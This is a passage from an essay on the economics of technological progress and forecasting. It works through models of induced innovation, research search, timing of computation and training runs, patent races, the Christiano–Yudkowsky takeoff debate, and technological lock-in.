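The profit from a machine depends on the price of the goods it helps to make and on how many workers will use it. Let H and L be the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and let P and Q be the prices of the goods that the two groups make. The profit from a machine for skilled workers, relative to one for unskilled workers, is

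relative profit = (P/Q)^(1/β) × (H/L)

where β is the share of each sector's income that goes to workers and not to the owners of machines. The first term is the price effect, which attracts inventors to whatever is scarce and therefore expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which attracts them to whatever is abundant, because a machine that more people can use will sell more copies. Hicks and Kennedy had considered only prices and costs, so the second effect was new to this theory.

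The two effects pull in opposite directions. If the number of skilled workers doubles while the number of unskilled workers stays the same, the market for machines that skilled workers use also doubles. But skilled workers now make more goods, so the price of those goods falls. How far it falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) finds that this elasticity regulates how strong the two effects are. With existing technology held fixed, the doubling multiplies the price term by 2^(−1/σ), and the price and market-size terms combined by 2^(1 − 1/σ).

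| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit | Inventors turn towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unskilled workers, now scarcer |
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 1 | neither |
| 2 | × 0.71 | × 2 | × 1.41 | skilled workers, now more abundant |

When σ is below 1, the two groups are hard to substitute for each other, the price falls a long way and inventors work on the scarcer input, as Hicks expected. When σ is above 1, they work on the more abundant one. So a forecaster who knows only that an input has become cheaper can't say whether research will move towards or away from it. For example, if AI developers can easily substitute computation for researchers' time, this reasoning implies that cheaper computation will draw research towards methods that use more of it.

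Acemoglu applied the model to American wages. Over about sixty years, the supply of college-educated workers grew much faster than the supply of other workers. If technology had not changed, their wage advantage should have shrunk a lot. It fell in the 1970s, when supply grew especially fast, but rose sharply in the 1980s and increased over the whole period. In the model, the extra supply reduces the wage advantage at first because technology takes time to change. Inventors then respond to the larger market with machines that make skilled workers more productive, and their wages recover.

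Past inventions of one kind can make further inventions of that kind easier, which Acemoglu calls state dependence and measures with a number δ from 0 (no effect) to 1. The relative wage of skilled workers ends up above its starting point if σ is greater than 2 − δ. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.25, doubling the relative supply of skilled workers first cuts their relative wage by 29% and eventually raises it to 41% above its original level.

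A competing explanation is that new technology always needs skilled people to adopt it. Acemoglu objects that weaving machines, interchangeable parts and the assembly line replaced skilled workers. His model can account for some of these cases too, because the number of unskilled workers in British cities grew quickly in the early nineteenth century, which made machines for them more profitable. Covering both periods with one rule is a strength of the model. But Acemoglu already knew what had happened to wages, and the result he wanted requires a particular range of values for σ and δ. The model shows that market size could have produced the pattern, which is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

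The newer theory only partly answers Nordhaus's criticism. Acemoglu took his tools from the growth theory that Paul Romer and others pioneered, which Nordhaus describes as a revival of the earlier work on induced innovation. Acemoglu replaced Kennedy's fixed menu with scientists who choose what to work on and build on past inventions. But he still had to assume how productive the scientists are in each field and how large δ is, and he acknowledged that existing data could not settle the extent of state dependence.

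### Research as a search

In all these theories, a firm or inventor knows what a line of research will deliver. Real researchers often don't know whether a route will work until they have paid to test it. The economist Martin Weitzman found a rule for this situation in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagines a set of closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a fee for opening it. The searcher opens them one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best prize found. In research, the boxes are routes, the fees are development costs, and the prize is the money the new technology saves.

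The rule is easiest to see with costs. Suppose a laboratory must reach a milestone and has two possible routes. The safe route, S, costs 2 to test and will certainly reach the milestone for a further 80. The risky route, R, costs 10 to test and has a 20% chance of reaching the milestone for a further 20 and an 80% chance of needing a further 120. R's further cost averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 120 = 100, so R costs more than S to test and, on average, more to complete. Which route should the laboratory test first?

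Weitzman's rule gives each route a single number, which for costs we can call its reservation cost. Imagine that the laboratory already has some way of reaching the milestone at cost z. If z is low, testing another route isn't worth the fee. If z is high, it is. The reservation cost is the value of z at which the laboratory would be indifferent, because the fee equals the expected saving:

Route S: 2 = z − 80, so z = 82

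Route R: 10 = 0.2 × (z − 20), so z = 70

The laboratory should test the route with the lowest reservation cost first, and stop once it has found a cost below the reservation costs of all the untested routes. So it tests R first. If R turns out to cost 20, it stops. If R turns out to cost 120, it tests S and uses that. The expected total is

10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (2 + 80) = 79.6

If the laboratory tests S first, it has a way of reaching the milestone for 80. Testing R is still worthwhile, because a 20% chance of saving 60 is worth 12 and the test costs 10. The expected total is

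2 + 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 80

The laboratory will test R whichever it tests first. If it starts with R, it avoids paying 2 to test S when R succeeds, which happens one time in five, so it saves 0.4 on average. A survey of later work, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), explains a similar example in the same way, noting that a searcher who opens the apparently better box first will open the other one too, whatever the first contains.

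The cost of R in its bad outcome does not affect the order in which the laboratory should investigate the routes. If failure meant a cost of 1,200 instead of 120, the reservation cost would still be 70 and the expected total would still be 79.6, because the laboratory would never use R after a failed test. Weitzman concluded that researchers should often investigate unlikely routes with large payoffs early, even though they will usually end up using another route. This gives a cost-minimising explanation for some of the sudden jumps in the historical record, because a laboratory that follows the rule usually reaches the milestone by the ordinary route, but one time in five it succeeds with R at a quarter of the cost.

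A simpler rule applies if each route either reaches the milestone or fails, and all successes are equally good. The searcher then starts with the route with the highest chance of success per dollar. A route that costs $1 million to test and has a 10% chance of working should come before one that costs $6 million and has a 30% chance. Testing the cheaper route first costs $6.4 million on average, compared with $6.7 million in the other order.

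However, the order often makes little difference to the total. In the S and R example, the wrong order costs the laboratory 0.4 out of 80, or half of one percent. Ignoring R would be more expensive, since S alone costs 82. In Weitzman's own example, a safe process is cheaper to develop, faster and better on average than a risky one, and is worth 55.5 on its own compared with 19.7. It is still best to develop the risky one first, but doing so raises the value only from 55.9 to 56.3. A research manager who preferred the safe process for some other reason would lose little by starting with it.

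Weitzman listed many things his model leaves out, and several are common in research. If the laboratory can afford to test only one route, it should choose S, because R alone would cost 110 on average. Testing R first makes sense only because S remains available. If the result for one route gives information about another, the best order can become very complicated. Laboratories can also abandon a project halfway or test several routes at once. In the example, testing both at once would cost 80 on average, only 0.4 more than the best sequence. It would also save time, so a laboratory in a race might prefer it.

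The example also assumes that the laboratory can't use a route without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and finds that both the order and the stopping rule can change. In this example, testing R first is still cheaper. Adopting S untested costs 80, while testing R first and keeping S in reserve costs 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 78.

### What this predicts, and what it requires

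The economic view predicts that research will change direction when relative costs change. Suppose experiments become 30% more expensive, perhaps because of a shortage of equipment. The test of S now costs 2.6 and the test of R costs 13. Their reservation costs rise to 82.6 and 85, so the laboratory tests S first. It then has a route that costs 80, which is below R's reservation cost, so it never tests R. Raising the price of every experiment by the same percentage has ended the riskier line of research, and with it the one-in-five chance of a very cheap route. Someone who extended the past trend in the cost of S would have had no reason to expect this.

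To make the prediction, though, the forecaster had to know that R existed, what it cost to test, how likely it was to work and how cheap it would be if it did. Small errors in these estimates can change the prediction. If R's chance of success is 15% and not 20%, its reservation cost at the original prices is 86.7 and the laboratory should start with S. The laboratory should start with R only if that chance is above about 16%. Few researchers could estimate their own chances that precisely, let alone those of a rival laboratory.

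Predicting the direction of a change takes less information than predicting its timing. A forecaster might be confident that if experiments become more expensive, researchers will be less likely to choose routes that need many of them, without knowing exactly when anyone will switch. But Acemoglu's result shows that for input prices, even the direction can depend on an elasticity that someone has to estimate.

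Weitzman's searcher also knows about every box from the start. Weitzman says his model excludes new opportunities that appear at random, so his rule can't account for the undiscovered methods that Yudkowsky's argument relies on.

Outsiders also have trouble learning which routes laboratories have already tried. In the original example, an observer who sees only the finished technology will find route S in use four times out of five, at a cost of 80, with no sign that the laboratory ever tested R.

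## When a milestone is attempted: waiting, racing and settling for less

In Weitzman's model, each route costs the same however long the laboratory waits. Real research often gets cheaper with time, so a laboratory also has to decide when to start. Waiting can save money or even let the laboratory finish sooner, but a rival may reach the milestone first. If the laboratory fears this, it may release a lesser version of what it was aiming for.

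### Waiting for a faster computer

Suppose a computation would take W years on the best computer a research group can afford today, and the speed that its budget buys doubles every T years. The group buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. If it waits s years before buying, it finishes at

finish(s) = s + W × 2^(−s/T)

The first term is the wait and the second is the run. Waiting longer raises the first and lowers the second, and the best starting date is where the derivative is zero:

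1 − (ln 2/T) × W × 2^(−s/T) = 0

If computing speed doubles every T months, a job that would take W months now will take W × 2^(−s/T) months after a wait of s months. The job finishes earliest when the wait is chosen so that the run takes T/ln 2 months, whatever the size of the job. If speed doubles every 18 months, that is about 26 months. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues derived this result in a tongue-in-cheek 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*.

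Computers get about 4% faster each month, and 4% of 26 months is roughly one month. Waiting therefore saves time overall only if the run would take longer than 26 months; otherwise the group should start now.

For a job that would take ten years at today's speed, the options look like this:

| Wait (years) | Run (years) | Finish (year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
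| 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

The group should wait about 3.3 years, and it will finish at about year 5.5. The start date doesn't need to be very exact, because starting anytime between year 2 and year 5 delays the finish by six months at most. A grant deadline could easily matter more.

The earliest possible finishing date also depends little on the size of the job. Doubling W delays it by exactly T, or 18 months, so a forecaster who underestimates the work by a factor of ten will be wrong by about five years. If the group starts immediately instead of waiting, the same mistake means that a job forecast to take 10 years takes 100.

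All of this relies on an extrapolated trend. *Simulations* (2012) does the same calculation for scientific computing and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If speeds stopped improving in year 2, a group that had planned to start in year 3.3 would finish in year 7.3, but it could have finished in year 6 by starting in year 2. The formula also assumes that the group is too small to affect the trend. If computers improve because people buy them, as Wright's law implies, they will not improve while every buyer waits.

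### Overtaken on the way to the stars

Space travellers have a similar problem. A crew that leaves today may arrive to find that people who left later in a faster ship have already settled there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because a civilisation could keep putting off the voyage as long as it expected ships to improve. He found that one departure date minimises the total time spent waiting and travelling, and that leaving after it means arriving later. For a journey of six light years, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, according to a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020).

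*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) addresses the same question for small probes that light would push to Alpha Centauri in 20 years. For a trip that long, waiting another year brings the arrival forward only if speeds are rising by more than about 5% a year. Even at the speed of light the trip would take a little over four years, so waiting could save at most about 16 years of travel.

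Kennedy thought it would be wrong to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough. In the closing paragraph of his paper, which Centauri Dreams quotes, he reasons that overall growth is the sum of many related sectors, so a discovery in one is unlikely to change the total suddenly. This is the extrapolators' argument about averaging many small improvements. Kennedy extrapolates a trend to predict how fast ships will be, then uses a model of choice to predict when people will depart.

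### How long should a training run last?

AI developers often face a deadline and not a job of fixed size. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computation as possible by a certain date. Starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline delivers computation in proportion to

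L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g, which is T/ln 2 in different notation. Any longer run would lose to one that started later.

Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year for chips alone, which gives a limit of 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, and adding their growth rate of 0.541 reduces the limit to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing even faster, and including their growth reduces the limit to 6.5 months. A developer who can add newly bought chips during the run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, which raises the limit to 10.2 months.

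Epoch AI later updated the estimate for chips and algorithms to 8.6 months. It also found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If both estimates hold, training runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth would then slow unless developers added chips more quickly. Someone who only extended the compute trend would not expect a slowdown then.

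*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* compared the original model with 95 past runs and concluded that developers do not choose their run lengths this way. The average run used a type of chip that was already 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs also did far more computation per dollar of chips, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for longer, although this counts the full price of reusable chips against a single run. New chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run of a few months by a few weeks usually gains nothing. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that progress in hardware and algorithms was too hard to predict for them to plan around it.

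The limits themselves did better, since the longest run in the data lasted six months and broke only the tightest limit then in use, 5.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues had argued that developers needn't do the calculation, because those who train for too long will fall behind others who happen to choose better. That could be right, but developers might also keep runs short because hardware breaks down or they want to release a product. So the data are a reason to expect runs of less than about a year, but only weak evidence that the trade-off in the model keeps them short.

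### Racing

A rival doesn't change the best time to start the ten-year computation above. With the same budget and computers, nobody can finish before year 5.5, so a group desperate to be first should also wait 3.3 years. Rivalry does change the timing if a group could finish sooner by paying more. Kennedy (2013) notes that only the first to arrive at a star can be sure of a return on their investment, and expects this to revive competition between groups.

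In 1968 the economist Yoram Barzel argued that such competition can produce inventions earlier than is best for society. Suppose an invention costs $100 million to develop at any date, and the interest rate is 10%. The yearly benefit it would bring grows by 5% a year with the economy. Delaying by a year saves $10 million in interest but loses one year's benefit, so the best time to invent is when the benefit reaches $10 million a year.

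Rival firms won't wait that long. A stream of benefits that starts at $5 million a year and grows by 5% is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.05) = $100 million, so a firm that could claim the whole stream would break even by inventing then. Any firm that waits for a profit risks losing the whole stream to a rival that accepts a slightly smaller profit. The invention therefore arrives when the benefit is $5 million a year, about 14 years before the best date. Waiting until the best date would have been worth about $26 million, valued at the earlier date, and the race eliminates all of that gain.

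In this example, competition always brings the date forward, but whether that is harmful depends on how much of the benefit the inventor can keep. If the inventor keeps half, racing firms break even when the total benefit reaches $10 million a year, which is the best date for society. A firm with no rivals would wait until it reaches $20 million, which is 14 years too late.

In Barzel's model, firms know that their research will succeed. In later patent-race models, such as Glenn Loury's from 1979, success comes at a random time and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, both to the winner and to society. Each laboratory pays $10 million to enter and then succeeds at an average rate of once in ten years. With an interest rate of 10%, the expected present value of the prize to n laboratories together is 100 × n/(n + 1) million dollars.

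| Laboratories | Average time to first success | Expected prize | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $50m | $10m | $40m |
| 2 | 5 years | $67m | $20m | $47m |
| 3 | 3.3 years | $75m | $30m | $45m |
| 9 | 1.1 years | $90m | $90m | $0 |

Two laboratories would be best for society. But a third laboratory can expect $25 million, an equal share of $75 million, for a stake of $10 million, so it joins. Others follow until there are nine and none expects a profit. Each newcomer gains partly by making success come earlier and partly by taking the prize from someone else, and only the earlier success benefits society. With nine laboratories, the milestone arrives in about a year on average, compared with five years with two.

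Both models assume that the winner takes everything. That fits a patent better than it fits AI, where several companies sell similar products and the second to release can still make money. There is some sign, however, that AI developers also feel pressure to release early. In a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, someone from Epoch AI writes that, as they understand it, developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. This is an outsider's impression, but it would explain why training runs tend to be shorter than the waiting model allows.

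Competition can make it easier to forecast when work on a milestone will start. A firm without rivals might start at almost any time after the work becomes profitable, depending on its patience and budget. When many firms are competing, one of them starts as soon as the work breaks even, so a forecaster who knows the trends in costs and benefits needs to know little about any particular firm.

Racing can also change what people produce. The Human Genome Project, an example from a reader's comment on *The longest training run*, faced a private rival with a faster sequencing method. The public project went on mapping the genome before sequencing the pieces, so the comment overstates the change when it says that the project had to switch to its rival's method. But the project gave priority to a rough draft, which it announced alongside its rival's in June 2000, almost three years before the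 finished version.

### The worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses this kind of behaviour to argue that AI progress will be smooth. He starts from the claim that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make the thing, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will make the worse version first. The same applies to the version before that, so by the time anyone reaches the milestone, something nearly as good already exists.

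Christiano made the claim specific by predicting that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He put the chance of a faster change at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

An easier version of a product arrives before the full version if, as quality drops, the product's value falls more slowly than its development cost. Suppose the full version would earn $50 million. It would cost $100 million to develop today, and the cost halves every year, so it starts to pay in year 1. A version 90% as good costs half as much to develop. If it would earn $40 million, it starts to pay after about four months, and someone looking for a profit will build it first. If it would earn only $10 million, it doesn't pay until year 2.3, and the full version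 arrives without a lesser version before it. Because the worse version costs half as much here, it comes first only if it earns more than half as much.

Yudkowsky replied that the value can fall to almost nothing. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the pile was almost able to do so but produced no useful power. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999, one fission leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, whereas at 1.001 the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong after 10,000 rounds and still growing. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

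The reactor is a good counterexample to the general rule, since the slightly worse version was easier and came first, but this made no difference. Whether AI research has such a threshold is less clear. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expects the time AI research takes to double its pace to shrink in stages, from perhaps a year to six months and then three. Astral Codex Ten adds that fission chains die out because neutrons escape or get absorbed, and that research has no obvious equivalent, since even a small improvement stays available for the next step.

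Yudkowsky's other main example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903. They had built earlier prototypes, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". The example holds for flight itself, but the first aeroplane was nearly useless for anything that people would pay for. This supports Christiano's narrower claim about usefulness, and it fits AI Impacts' finding that product features jump more often than measures of what a product is for. But AI Impacts also counted the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as a large jump, so measuring usefulness does not remove every jump.

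### What are the competitors aiming at?

The two men also disagreed about how the human brain evolved. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build reactors, so Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or make technology. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change suddenly when an improvement is found by chance. AI companies are working hard to make their products useful, so they are unlikely to leave a cheap and enormous improvement unused for long. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

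At this point Christiano argues for a smooth trend entirely from the behaviour of economic agents, not from AI's past progress. He argues that people look for improvements and adopt them as soon as they are profitable, so no large ones are left unused. Yudkowsky used a similar picture of researchers against Cotra's forecast, arguing that they would find a quicker route than the one she had extrapolated. The two conclusions are compatible if researchers switch to the new route while it is still only slightly better than the old one.

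Yudkowsky doubts that researchers search this thoroughly. He argued that many important inventions came from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no other team that large, with that much computing power, was building a similar Go program. He thinks the decisive step in AI could also come from an odd prototype at the edge of a very well-funded field.

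Christiano accepts that progress can jump in uncrowded fields. He attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which individual programmers had been in the lead, and he thinks even that gain was equivalent to only a few years of progress. He expects fewer opportunities for such jumps as spending on AI grows.

But how crowded a field is depends on how one defines it. In 1903 few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but many more were working on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, someone can define the field narrowly enough to say that it was uncrowded. Christiano's rule is useful for forecasting only if he defines the field beforehand.

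His better answer is that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In an important field, he expects people to notice a new technology and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one. Forecasters could then follow both curves and estimate when they will cross. In the example of routes A and B, route B would have a public record before year 6.6. That depends on how long B takes to catch up and whether its developers publish. A private project could do years of work in secret, and outsiders would see only the jump.

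Some products also earn nothing until a regulator approves them. A self-driving car that is almost good enough for approval, for example, brings in no fares. Yudkowsky expects this to weaken the incentive to build intermediate versions, or at least to keep them out of the economic statistics. This objection applies more strongly to Christiano's prediction about world output than to a prediction about what AI can do in a laboratory.

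Progress that is smooth on one measure may not be smooth on the measure people care about. In a comment on the debate that Astral Codex Ten recounts, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting a standard set of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from that trend how well a model had to predict text to be useful. Christiano responded by offering forecasts of more practical measures, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. That makes his view easier to test than Yudkowsky's, which permits smooth progress for years and a sudden change at the end. The two took another three months to find a question they would bet on, the date by which AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their odds on it differed only a little.

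## Habit and lock-in as a third explanation

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how thoroughly researchers search for better methods. Since the 1960s, some economists and historians have argued that researchers search mostly near what they already know. On this view, researchers start from the technology they have and work on whatever is giving them trouble, without comparing all the possible routes or following a law of progress. They often continue in the same direction for decades.

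### Search routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out the best-known version of this view in 1982. According to *Evolutionary Economic Theory*, they claimed that firms follow "rather rigid rules or routines" instead of maximising profits. A routine is something an organisation has learned to do and can repeat. Firms have routines for research too, such as one that might keep the present process while profits are acceptable and try small variations on it when they aren't.

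Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, explain why this kind of search stays local. Engineers can't fully write down much of what they know, and they can rarely predict from theory how a new design will perform, so they have to build and test it. Each firm therefore tends to know only one or a few ways of making its product. Firms in the same industry that face the same prices often perform very differently, which is hard to explain if they all choose the cheapest method from the same list.

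Even so, an industry whose firms search by habit can appear to respond to prices. Suppose a firm pays $10 an hour for both labour and machine time. Its engineers tinker without thinking about prices and find two variations. One saves 2 hours of labour per unit but needs 3 more hours of machine time, so it would add $10 to the cost. The other saves 3 hours of machine time per unit but needs 2 more hours of labour, so it would save $10, and the firm adopts it. If the wage were $20, the firm would adopt the labour-saving variation instead. A rise in wages would therefore make the whole industry use less labour, although nobody had looked for ways to save it.

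Nelson and Winter argued in *Factor Price Changes and Factor Substitution in an Evolutionary Model* (1975) that economists could derive such responses to price changes without assuming that firms literally maximise anything. A change in the direction of technology after a price change is therefore weaker evidence for the cost-minimising model than it seems.

### Bottlenecks

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, accepted that inventors ultimately want to make money. But Salter had pointed out that a firm gains by cutting any of its costs, so Rosenberg thought the profit motive couldn't explain why engineers solved one problem before another. He looked for "focusing devices", events or technical problems that direct attention to one thing.

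One of his examples is high-speed steel, an alloy for cutting metal that Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited in Paris in 1900. Lathes, which shape metal by turning it against a cutting tool, had previously made heavy cuts in hard metal at 18 to 22 feet a minute. The new steel could cut at 80 to 100 feet a minute, but existing lathes couldn't withstand the strain, and their other parts couldn't run fast enough. Over the next decade, manufacturers made the frames heavier and the drives stronger, and replaced a primitive speed control with gears that the operator could change with a lever.

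A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted that manufacturers would strengthen their lathes, without knowing the cost of any alternative. This is an advantage over the cost-minimising model, which needs a list of routes. Predicting how much lathes would improve would have been harder, because the new gears went well beyond what the steel required. Rosenberg observed that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

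Strikes could also prompt employers to look for new methods. When boilermakers in Manchester went on strike in the 1830s, their employer, William Fairbairn, developed a riveting machine. By his account, two men and a boy using the machine could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed by hand in a twelve-hour day. That is 3 hours of labour instead of 48, so the machine would probably have paid for itself before the strike too. Hicks thought such inventions were uncommon. If Fairbairn had been comparing all his options, he might have looked for a riveting machine sooner.

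Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. His examples are mostly problems that led to an invention, and he didn't count the strikes and bottlenecks that led to none.

### Paradigms and trajectories

Bottlenecks explain what engineers do next, but not why an industry might move in one direction for fifty years. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) proposed, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, that engineers in a field share a paradigm. A paradigm includes a view of which problems matter, which methods are likely to solve them and what counts as an improvement. A technological trajectory is the path of improvement that engineers follow within a paradigm.

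Engineers who worked on thermionic valves, the glass tubes in early radios and computers, tried to reduce heat loss, control the vacuum, and make the valves smaller and more reliable. When transistors replaced valves, heat loss became less important and miniaturisation much more important. Someone who extrapolated the trends in valves might have forecast valves correctly but failed to predict how electronics would develop.

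This theory gives extrapolators a reason to expect steady trends. Studies of aircraft, steelmaking and microchips have found that they developed along fairly orderly paths. Dosi and Nelson point out that if engineers could reshape technologies freely, designs should become more and more varied, because customers have different needs and prices differ between countries. Production has also become more mechanised across industries and countries, largely regardless of relative prices. Prices still matter within a paradigm, but only up to a point. For example, it is hard to imagine making very pure silicon with current knowledge without using a lot of energy, however expensive energy becomes.

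But Dosi and Nelson warn that even engineers who know their technology's trajectory can't reliably estimate how long progress along it will take or what it will cost. Forecasters also can't infer from the current paradigm when it will run out or what will replace it.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

Sometimes a technology stays ahead because many people have already adopted it. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

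In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. (They are separate from routes A and B in the earlier example.) People choose between them one at a time, in random order, and keep what they choose. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the rest, type S, naturally prefer B. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next person, perhaps because manufacturers learn from experience or more people know how to use it.

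Suppose the technology that a person prefers is worth $100 to them at the start, the other is worth $55, and each earlier adoption adds $10. Then the values are

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 100 + 10a | 55 + 10b |
| Type S | 55 + 10a | 100 + 10b |

where a and b are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. If A gets five ahead, its lead is worth $50 to a person of type S, which is more than the $45 by which they would otherwise prefer B. From then on both types choose A, and B never gets another customer. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

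On average, one technology wins after 25 adoptions, and there is less than a 1% chance that neither has won after 100. Someone who knows all the values can predict that one technology will take over, but can only guess which. Small subsidies also stop working. If A wins when it has 15 users and B has 10, by the thousandth adoption A will be worth about $9,755 more than B, even to people who started out preferring B.

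The technology that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, technology A is worth $100 and gains $10 with each adoption, and technology B is worth $90 and gains $20. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after them. By the hundredth adoption A is worth $1,090, but B would have been worth $2,070 if everyone had chosen it. Each person made the best choice available to them, and the first had no reason to give up $10 to benefit the others.

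A single company that expected to make all hundred adoptions itself would have accepted the $10 loss. Arthur rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology or can pay others to try the less developed one. He also assumes that people can't delay their choice. Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner, because the two technologies can share the market indefinitely if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

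Arthur thought that petrol cars might have beaten steam cars in this way, after a few petrol models gained a temporary lead between 1896 and 1898. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and run on fuel that was no more expensive. But that was an estimate for an engine nobody was mass-producing, so it's weak evidence that steam would have been better.

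### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys that way in 1873 to stop his typewriter's typebars from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and teachers taught what employers wanted. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this had locked in QWERTY even though the later Dvorak layout was arguably faster. Retraining was expensive, and typists had little reason to learn a layout that few machines had.

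Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. A 1944 US Navy study had found that typists who switched to Dvorak became up to 75% faster, but the study had serious flaws. A 1956 study for another government agency found QWERTY at least as efficient, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout* (Interesting Thing of the Day). Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak ahead by only 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

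Suppose Dvorak makes a typist 5% faster, and retraining takes 100 hours. The typist would recover those hours only after doing work that would have taken about 2,100 hours at the old speed. Retraining might be worthwhile for a professional typist, but someone who types for an hour a day would need nearly six years to recover the time. Most people who stay with QWERTY are therefore making a reasonable choice.

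Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that QWERTY does little harm, but they don't show that it won because it was better. An early lead is still a plausible explanation for why nearly everyone uses it. For forecasting, the size of the loss matters more than why QWERTY won. If people get stuck only with technologies that are almost as good as the alternatives, a cost-minimising model that ignores lock-in will sometimes predict the wrong route but will rarely be far wrong about the cost.

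### Chips and neural networks

In AI, the losses could be larger. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example was deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Graphics chips, originally developed for video games, were much better. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team trained a network of similar size on a few machines with graphics chips.

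Later chips could do the opposite and protect the current leader. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that could run only transformers, and argued that a rival design would have to run better on general-purpose chips than transformers run on chips built for them. This argument resembles Arthur's model, because each new user of transformers makes it more worthwhile to build chips and software for the next. But Etched had a commercial interest in the argument, and general-purpose AI chips can run many other designs. Researchers can also adapt a new design to existing chips, as Albert Gu and Tri Dao did in 2023 with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

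### Are switching costs just another cost?

An economist can reply that all of this fits the cost-minimising model, because retraining people and replacing equipment also cost money. Local search may save money too, since familiar methods are cheaper to test. Economists have had similar ideas since at least 1969, when Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that progress often improves only the technique a firm is using. Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) links their argument to induced innovation.

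The laboratory with $10 million from the earlier example could reach its milestone by route B in year 10 or by route A in year 13.3. If switching to B costs a further $5 million, the laboratory has to wait until year 11, when B's own cost falls to $5 million. If switching costs $9 million, B also takes until year 13.3. If switching costs more than that, the laboratory stays with A and the extrapolator's forecast is exactly right, even though B itself would by then cost a tenth as much as A.

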